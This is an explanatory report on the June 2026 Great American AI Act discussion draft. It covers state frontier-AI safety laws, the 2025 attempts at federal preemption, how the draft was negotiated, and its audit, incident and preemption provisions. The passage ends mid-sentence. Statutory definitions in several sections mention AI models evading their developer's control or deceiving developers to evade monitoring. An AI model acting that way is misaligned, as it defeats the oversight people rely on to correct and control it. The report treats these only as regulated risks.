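# The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026: how it was received and its prospects in Congress

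## Background: state AI laws, federal preemption and the attempts of 2025

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a proposed United States law that would regulate the largest developers of artificial intelligence and block some state AI laws for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released it on June 4, 2026 as a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment. A discussion draft has no bill number and no formal status in Congress until a member introduces it. The 269-page draft covers topics from cybersecurity to mass layoffs. Its safety rules for AI developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. In November, after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan published revisions that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Congress has passed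 none of these texts.

Most of the dispute over the June draft concerns state regulation of AI. Three state legislatures had already passed safety laws for the companies the draft covers, and Republicans in Congress had tried and failed twice in 2025 to halt state regulation.

### Federal floors and federal ceilings

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. LSU Law's *Federal Preemption* distinguishes explicit preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute that a subject belongs to the federal government, from implicit preemption, which follows from a conflict between the two laws. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, explain that federal law can implicitly preempt a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law frustrates a federal aim such as a uniform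 national system. A federal AI statute that doesn't mention the states could therefore still override some state rules, which is one reason drafters specify which state laws they intend to preserve.

A federal floor is a national minimum that leaves states free to demand more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, cites the Clean Water Act, under which states may not set weaker pollution standards than the federal ones but may set stricter ones, and states have done so. A federal ceiling forbids states to go beyond the federal rule. For example, federal law specifies the labels on medical devices and limits what a state may add without permission from the Food and Drug Administration. According to LSU Law, a federal court barred Massachusetts from enforcing a law that required more information on hearing-aid labels.

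If a federal rule is a floor, states can keep stricter rules of their own, but if it is a ceiling, no state can require more, even when the federal rule is weak. Congress can also forbid state rules without replacing them with a federal one, as the first of the 2025 proposals would have done.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California was the first state to regulate frontier AI. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The California Governor's Office presented the law as filling a gap left by "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading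 artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, then followed SB 53 so closely that long passages of the three texts are identical.

All three laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

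The harm at issue is catastrophic risk. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
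- the model, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and neither lawful federal activity nor information already available elsewhere counts as a source of catastrophic risk.

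A large developer must write and publish a safety framework. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report with each new model, promptly report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially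 false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

Under these laws, a company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises. The laws don't specify how safe a model has to be, so they are fairly light as safety regulation. Their main effect is to let an attorney general enforce what the leading companies already did voluntarily.

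A "critical safety incident" includes a death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, any harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Deadlines for other incidents differ by state, as do several other provisions.

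| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Status on June 4, 2026 | In force | Enacted, not yet in force | Through the legislature, unsigned |
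| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |

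Only California's law was in force when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. New York's legislature passed a first version of its law in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the rewrite adopted California's thresholds but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version. In Illinois, SB 315 cleared the legislature on May 29, six days before the June draft appeared, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

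The audit requirement sets Illinois apart. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, also describes Illinois's anonymous channel for employees' warnings as new, but California's statute already has the same channel, including the monthly updates for the employee and the quarterly reports to directors.

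Lawyers disagree about how much trouble three such laws make for a company. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "a de facto national compliance standard", since a developer that meets them will sell the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at Skadden, describes "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". The first description fits the frontier safety laws better, because their definitions match almost word for word and a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor has dealt with the largest differences. The better argument for a single federal rule is that the next state does not have to copy the template, and state AI laws on other subjects have no common template.

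The three laws also let developers follow federal rules in place of some or all of the state's requirements. California and New York allow this for incident reporting, provided the state has designated the federal rule as at least equivalent. New York would still get copies of the reports. Illinois allows the same substitution for its whole act, but only if the federal standard requires outside audits as strict as its own. California and Illinois also preempt local regulation. California bars local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

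### How a bill becomes law, and when it lapses

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it and it receives a number. In the House, the Speaker then refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to take it up, and most bills go no further. If the chair takes it up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. The House can normally pass the bill by a simple majority. For uncontroversial bills, leaders can use a faster procedure that requires a two-thirds vote.

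Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats in the 119th Congress, so an ordinary bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

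All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, and the 119th ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not completed its passage by then lapses, and a member of the new Congress who wants to revive it must reintroduce it, with a new number and committee referral. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft with seven months left, and an election campaign took up much of that time. Members who lose their seats in November can still vote in the lame-duck session, which runs from the election until the new Congress begins.

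In 2025 opponents of state AI laws tried two common ways around these obstacles. One was budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The other was to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass.

### The attempts of 2025

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except for laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214.

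In the Senate, reconciliation removed the need for Democratic votes but required every provision to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that this withheld $42 billion unless states gave up enforcing their AI laws. Her account, published by the committee as *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors, and that parents whose children had died from online harms also lobbied against the measure.

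Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state child safety and privacy laws, and agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted certain laws. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, that deal collapsed during the series of amendment votes held before a reconciliation bill passes, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in moving to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1, 2025 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

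That count overstates the breadth of the opposition, since the 99 include Cruz, the measure's main advocate. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters and a united Democratic party. With 53 seats, the Republicans could lose only three of their own, and once the compromise had failed, their leaders had no reason to make other members vote for a provision that was going to lose. The vote is good evidence that a broad moratorium with no federal rules behind it could not pass on Republican votes alone, but much weaker evidence of how senators would treat a narrower measure.

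In November Republican leaders in the House tried again, with Trump's encouragement, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so people with stalled proposals often try to attach them to it. But the bill depends on votes from both parties, and its managers tend to drop provisions that endanger that support. Democrats and a number of Republicans objected to including preemption, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, acknowledged that it would have to go into another bill. The proposal never came to a vote. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AI provisions that did survive, which deal with how the military and the intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

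On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". The order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of that standard, and gave instructions to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. It also returned to broadband money, telling the Commerce Department to withhold certain funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and other agencies to consider doing the same with their grants. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the administration would leave state laws on child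 safety alone.

An executive order directs the federal government but cannot repeal a state statute, as opponents in both parties immediately pointed out. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Lau and colleagues quote Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that "only Congress can preempt state laws". The administration could use the order to threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of grants, but anyone who wanted to eliminate the state laws still needed a federal statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on January 1.

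## How Obernolte and Trahan came to write the draft

After the failures of 2025, Republicans who wanted to override state AI laws needed Democratic votes to get an ordinary bill through the Senate. Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support such a bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In the spring of 2026 he found Lori Trahan, who says she joined the negotiations because of a new AI model that could find and exploit security flaws in most of the world's software.

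### The two authors

Obernolte developed video games before he entered politics, and has represented California's 23rd district since 2021. Allen notes in *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation* that Obernolte is the only current member of Congress with an advanced degree in artificial intelligence. He received it from UCLA in 1997. In 2024 he chaired the House's bipartisan Task Force on AI, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force's report that December contained 66 findings and 85 recommendations, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

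Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* reported that around that time Obernolte argued AI rules needed support from both parties, so that they would not change whenever power did. In his next large effort, however, he led the committee push for the ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill designed to pass without Democrats. He later complained that people had misunderstood him and said that states should have a role in AI while Congress regulated interstate commerce, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, he also had a practical reason to work with Democrats again.

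Trahan, a former congressional chief of staff who later worked in advertising technology, has represented Massachusetts's 3rd district since 2019. She did not sit on the task force, and was better known for bills on transparency at social media companies. In an opening statement at a hearing on May 21, 2025, she attacked the moratorium as a giveaway to the technology industry. But she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, and she objected to the moratorium partly because it would give Congress another reason to delay. Her position left room for a deal in which federal rules replaced state ones.

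Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that neither has a leadership role on the committee. Trahan co-chairs the House Democrats' Policy and Communications Committee and is a senior whip, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of her. Neither post gives her the power to schedule a markup, and Bullock saw no sign that party leaders backed either author.

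### Mythos and the negotiation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of security flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reported that Mythos could also turn such flaws into working attacks with no human help beyond an initial instruction. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a small group of organisations, including banks and large technology companies, access for defensive work.

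The announcement alarmed Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). At a quiet gathering of House members, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*).

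In a May opinion article for CommonWealth Beacon, *Congress must act now on AI*, Trahan wrote that her talks with Obernolte came "after Mythos". No federal law governed how companies built or tested the most powerful models, she wrote, and no independent auditor verified their safety claims. She also had a local reason, the 2020 closure of the Brooks Brothers clothing factory in Haverhill, Massachusetts. She argued that Congress should have acted years before those workers lost their jobs. She wanted the largest developers to publish safety plans and comply with them, with private auditors accredited by the government checking their compliance. Under her proposals, employers would have to disclose when AI caused a mass layoff, and the people who maintain open-source software, on which much else depends, would get funding and access to frontier models for security work.

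The evidence that Mythos led Trahan to negotiate is her own statement, which she made while campaigners in her state were attacking the talks. The dates and the general change of mood fit her account. Mythos explains the timing better than the content, since she had been asking for transparency and outside audits of technology companies for years.

If the talks began after April 7, Obernolte and Trahan had about eight weeks to produce 269 pages. They could work that fast because they built on earlier work. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions repeat California's SB 53 almost word for word, and Zweifel-Keegan traced other parts to priorities that Obernolte had already endorsed in the task force's report.

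Trahan agreed to preemption as her part of the bargain. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, she said the negotiation had not begun with preemption, and that she would accept it only in return for the strongest possible federal standard. She regarded preemption without such a standard as another moratorium. She said she had held a "red line" throughout, that the federal government would regulate the development of frontier models while states kept full authority over how people deploy and use AI. She also insisted on preserving general state laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

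Preemption would also expire, in December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026. Trahan wanted an end date because of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it and then never had to decide whether it was working. An expiry date would force members to return to the subject. It also partly answered an objection she had raised in 2025, that blocking state laws lets Congress put off its work.

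Obernolte did not take part in the interview, so this is one side's account of the bargaining, but the outline of the trade is fairly clear from the draft. Obernolte, who had supported blocking state laws with almost nothing to replace them, agreed to binding duties and outside audits for the largest developers. Trahan, who had helped defeat the moratorium, accepted a broad but temporary limit on the states.

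Many Democrats saw no reason to make a deal. They expected to do well in November, and Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that much of the party preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final law. This largely explains why Obernolte's search took months. Trahan thought delay was the greater danger, because a few private companies would set the rules in the meantime. In Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), she said she would not have started if she "didn't believe that something needs to happen this year". Waiting would probably have given her party more bargaining power, but it would also have meant at least another seven months without federal rules, with no guarantee that a new majority could get its own bill through the Senate or past Trump.

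### The campaign to stop the deal

Press reports made the talks public in mid-May, and campaigners concentrated on Trahan, whom many saw as an ally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, launched a petition in Massachusetts with Public Citizen, Encode and others. The petition had more than 3,800 signatures when ARI announced it, according to MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*. Some Massachusetts state lawmakers had already urged Trahan not to sponsor a preemption bill.

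On May 21 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and more than 40 other organisations asked Trahan to leave the negotiations and say publicly that she would oppose any federal AI bill that preempted state law. The signatories ranged from the American Federation of Teachers and Greenpeace USA to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. They offered to help her write minimum federal standards that states could exceed. They warned that preemption could endanger Massachusetts's ban on deepfake revenge porn and other states' laws on the safe design of online services for children. They also reminded her that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, was spending heavily in the midterms to support preemption.

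ARI announced an advertising campaign in Trahan's district on June 1, three days before the draft became public. By then the petition had a little over 4,000 signatures, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes the two advertisements and puts the spending at six figures. One opened with footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations, warned that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back civil rights, and accused Trahan of siding with them. The other showed headlines about chatbots, suicide and a school shooting over a mournful "Amazing Grace", then asked viewers to call her office.

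The MASSterList columnist, who considered Trahan an ideological ally of ARI, called the advertisements character assassination. They were certainly a poor guide to the deal, because discrimination by employers and harm from chatbots arise mostly when companies use AI, and Trahan had said in May that states would keep the power to protect residents from such harms. Critics could fairly question whether the draft's wording would keep that promise, and Carson made a more careful case on that point after the release. The campaign posed little threat to Trahan's seat, since she faced only token opposition for re-election, but it showed other Democrats how they might be attacked for working with Republicans on preemption.

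### The White House and the order of June 2

In March the White House had published its own framework for AI legislation, in which it urged Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The administration then moved towards more oversight because of Mythos. In May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to unreleased models. CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements with it, dating from 2024.

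The White House also drafted an executive order under which developers could volunteer their models for federal review up to 90 days before public release, according to Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump called off the signing on May 21, telling reporters he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Lau and Frame cite a report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had objected. On June 2, Trump signed, without a ceremony, a version with a shorter review.

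Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order's wording, this review comes before even a restricted release like that of Mythos, though press accounts described a review before public release.

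The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also leaves state AI laws in place, which disappointed companies that wanted relief from them. One person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead" and that companies were growing impatient. The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met leaders of both parties on Capitol Hill.

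It is unclear how much the White House was involved in the June draft. Zweifel-Keegan reports a rumor that it had worked with Obernolte on the bill's priorities, but could not establish how closely they had coordinated or which of the administration's shifting positions the bill might reflect. The only on-the-record statement is House Speaker Mike Johnson's promise, on the eve of the release, to coordinate the wider discussion of AI legislation with the president. The draft contained several strict requirements for companies, which is some evidence against close cooperation, because the White House had been skeptical of such requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. Trump's order and the draft came two days apart, but this is weak evidence either way because he had originally planned to sign the order in May.

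### The release

Four other members joined Obernolte and Trahan on June 4, making three from each party: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Of the four, only Houchin and Peters sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Franklin had served on Obernolte's task force (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). Lieu, its Democratic co-chair, did not join. He was by then helping plan AI policy for a possible Democratic majority, and he told reporters that week that states would have to act until Congress could.

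The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), includes statements from all six supporters. Only Houchin mentioned state laws, warning that fifty different sets of rules would put American companies behind China. Peters sounded more tentative, calling the draft an encouraging first step and saying he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

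Illinois's legislature had passed SB 315 six days earlier, and Zweifel-Keegan thought the timing was probably not a coincidence. The Illinois vote may have hurried Obernolte and Trahan, but it can hardly have prompted the draft, because Trahan had already told a reporter by mid-May that an agreement could come within days.

Obernolte and Trahan set out their case the same day in a Bloomberg Law article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They called Trump's order an important step and asked whether the country's laws could keep up. They argued that people's protection should not depend on their zip code, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50. One national standard, they wrote, would extend the best state rules to everyone and spare developers dozens of legal regimes. State attorneys general could choose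 to help enforce it. They also argued that the framework could survive changes of Congress and president because both parties had written it.

The zip code argument supports a federal floor at least as well as it supports preemption, because Congress could protect people in every state and still let states do more. Blocking state laws is necessary only if the goal is to give developers a single set of rules. The article does not use the word "preempt" or mention the three-year limit, a concession that Trahan would soon cite in the draft's defense.

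## What the June draft would have required, and which state laws it would have blocked

The first of the draft's four titles contains both halves of Obernolte and Trahan's bargain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would put safety duties only on companies that train the largest models, but it would limit state laws on the development of any AI model.

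### Which companies the safety rules would cover

The June draft defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold that California, New York and Illinois use, 10^26 operations. To count as a "frontier developer", a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no such minimum. A "large frontier developer" is one with more than $500 million in revenue, the same figure the states use.

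Because of the $50 million test, the federal transparency rules would not apply to a well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model before it had many customers. The preemption clause would probably also exempt that start-up from the basic reports that California requires of every frontier developer.

The draft defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws, but it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so the combined losses from many smaller attacks could count.

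### Safety frameworks and reports on new models

Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The ten required topics, the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for publishing material changes closely follow California's law.

Each company would choose its own risk thresholds, as under the state laws. But the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the published documents and write rules on the thresholds and methods companies use to assess risk. The department could use that power, which would expire after three years, to turn a duty for companies to keep their own promises into something closer to a safety standard.

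Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover much the same information as the reports that the states require. A company could redact trade secrets and security details if it gave reasons and kept the originals for five years, but it could not knowingly make false statements about catastrophic risk in the report. No official would have to approve the model before its release, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that no agency could veto the release.

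The draft is weaker than California's law on reporting risks from internal use of AI models. California requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks. The draft would have CAISI open a confidential channel for such reports, but it does not expressly require developers to file them or set a schedule for doing so.

### Outside audits

Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that assesses whether a developer adequately controls catastrophic risk. Under the draft, CAISI's director would license IVOs and the states would have no role, although Zweifel-Keegan calls them "state-licensed". Developers would have a year from enactment to hire an IVO, and audits would follow every six months.

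An IVO would check whether the company had obeyed the law and its own framework, and whether its precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It sets no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a less useful one. The draft contains no method for weighing, say, medical advances against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. IVOs would propose their own methods when they applied for a license, and CAISI would have to find them adequate.

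The company would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would send its report to CAISI with any corrections it recommended. Within 30 days the company would send CAISI its planned response, together with the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the company another seven to answer.

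These reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although CAISI would publish summaries of findings across companies. Illinois requires each developer to publish a redacted version of its own audit, so the public would see less of the federal audits, even though they would be more frequent.

A company could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, failing to keep records, or leaving out or falsifying the post-audit report. The larger weakness of the audits is that the section contains no fine for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. Bullock thinks CAISI might try to close this gap by regulation, but warns that courts have been skeptical of agencies that stretch their powers this way. If a catastrophe followed a bad audit, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing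 evidence.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Frontier developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI. The term covers unauthorized access to model weights, failure of a model's safeguards, and loss of control of a model. This definition is broader than the states' because it doesn't require that anyone was harmed, but narrower because it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

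If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the draft's text would give the developer 24 hours to alert a law enforcement agency. The official summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, instead describes this as a report to CAISI, as does the Future of Privacy Forum. The difference could matter because the 24-hour rule is written as an exception to the 15-day rule. In what looks like a drafting mistake, a company that had alerted law enforcement to the most dangerous kind of incident might never have to tell CAISI if the text is read literally.

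The whistleblower section would forbid employers to punish workers or contractors for reporting what they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal law on AI. The official summary mentions only AI companies, but the text covers almost any employer. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and sue in federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double back pay and compensation. Contracts could not waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration.

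Bullock considers this protection weak because it does not cover warnings about serious dangers that don't violate any law. State whistleblower laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations, so the federal version would add little for most employees of frontier developers. It also lacks the anonymous internal reporting channel that California and Illinois require.

Frontier developers that broke the transparency rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A company that was 30 days late with its framework could owe up to $30 million. Zweifel-Keegan considers this far harsher than the state laws, which have maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty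 a day. For a simple, long-running failure such as a missing framework, the federal penalty would probably be larger. It would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which the states' civil penalties do not cover.

The US attorney general could sue to collect the penalties. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the confidential reports could also sue, but not while a federal case over the same violation was under way.

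### A new legal basis for CAISI

The draft would establish CAISI by statute and make it the main administrator of these rules. The center would still test American and foreign models and write voluntary guidance, and it would also license IVOs, review their audits and receive incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes CAISI as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory standards agency in the Commerce Department. The draft would have the Commerce Secretary establish the center but does not place it in NIST, which Bullock reads as moving it out of that agency.

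The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 through 2029. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

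The draft's confidentiality clause fits badly with CAISI's new role. If a company gave CAISI information under the center's listed duties, no government at any level could use it to regulate that company's activities. But those duties include reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement.

### The rest of the draft

Most of the 269 pages deal with other subjects. Employers would have to state in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. The education provisions offer scholarships, grants for AI teaching, and up to eight centers at community colleges and technical schools. The draft would give a permanent legal basis to a shared national pool of computing power and data, and create programs for testing AI systems. It would extend to 2035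 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, and fund security work on widely used open-source software. Other sections raise some penalties for fraud, and for impersonating federal officials with AI. The Commerce Department would study how federal agencies pressure AI companies over what their products display.

### The preemption clause

Under the clause, states and localities could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" laws or regulations "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". They could still regulate how people use AI, so Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) overstated the clause's reach when it reported, on the day of the release, that the draft would "freeze state laws on the topic for three years". But the clause has no size threshold, so it would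 block state laws on how small companies develop models even though no federal safety duty applied to them.

The draft separates development from use at the point of deployment. "Development" means what a developer does to a model before then, including choosing its training goals, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available for use, copying or combination with other software. A company that fine-tunes another company's model counts as the developer of the modified version, so its fine-tuning is a federal matter.

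Three exceptions limit the clause:

- It does not affect laws of general applicability, meaning laws that are not specific to AI, or common-law remedies such as lawsuits over defective products. Trahan's office gives civil rights, labor, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy as examples of general laws that would survive.
- It does not affect state laws on activities that occur upon or after deployment, including the sale and use of products built on a model.
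- States keep the powers that the draft itself gives them, such as their attorneys general's right to enforce the federal rules.

The clause would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The transparency rules, the audits and CAISI's new legal basis would expire on the same day, but the whistleblower protections would have no end date.

The preemption clause has no stated delay, while companies would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Because the clause would block California's framework requirement, which is already in force, companies could go for up to a year without any enforceable duty to have a framework. The federal audits might then run for only two years. The one-year schedule is also tight. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish CAISI and three more months to appoint its director, leaving about seven months to write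 the licensing rules and license the first IVOs.

### The state laws affected

In its list of questions and answers, Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. As Roll Call points out, the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. The states could no longer enforce those laws as their own, but their attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal version. The office separately named two California laws that the draft would preempt:

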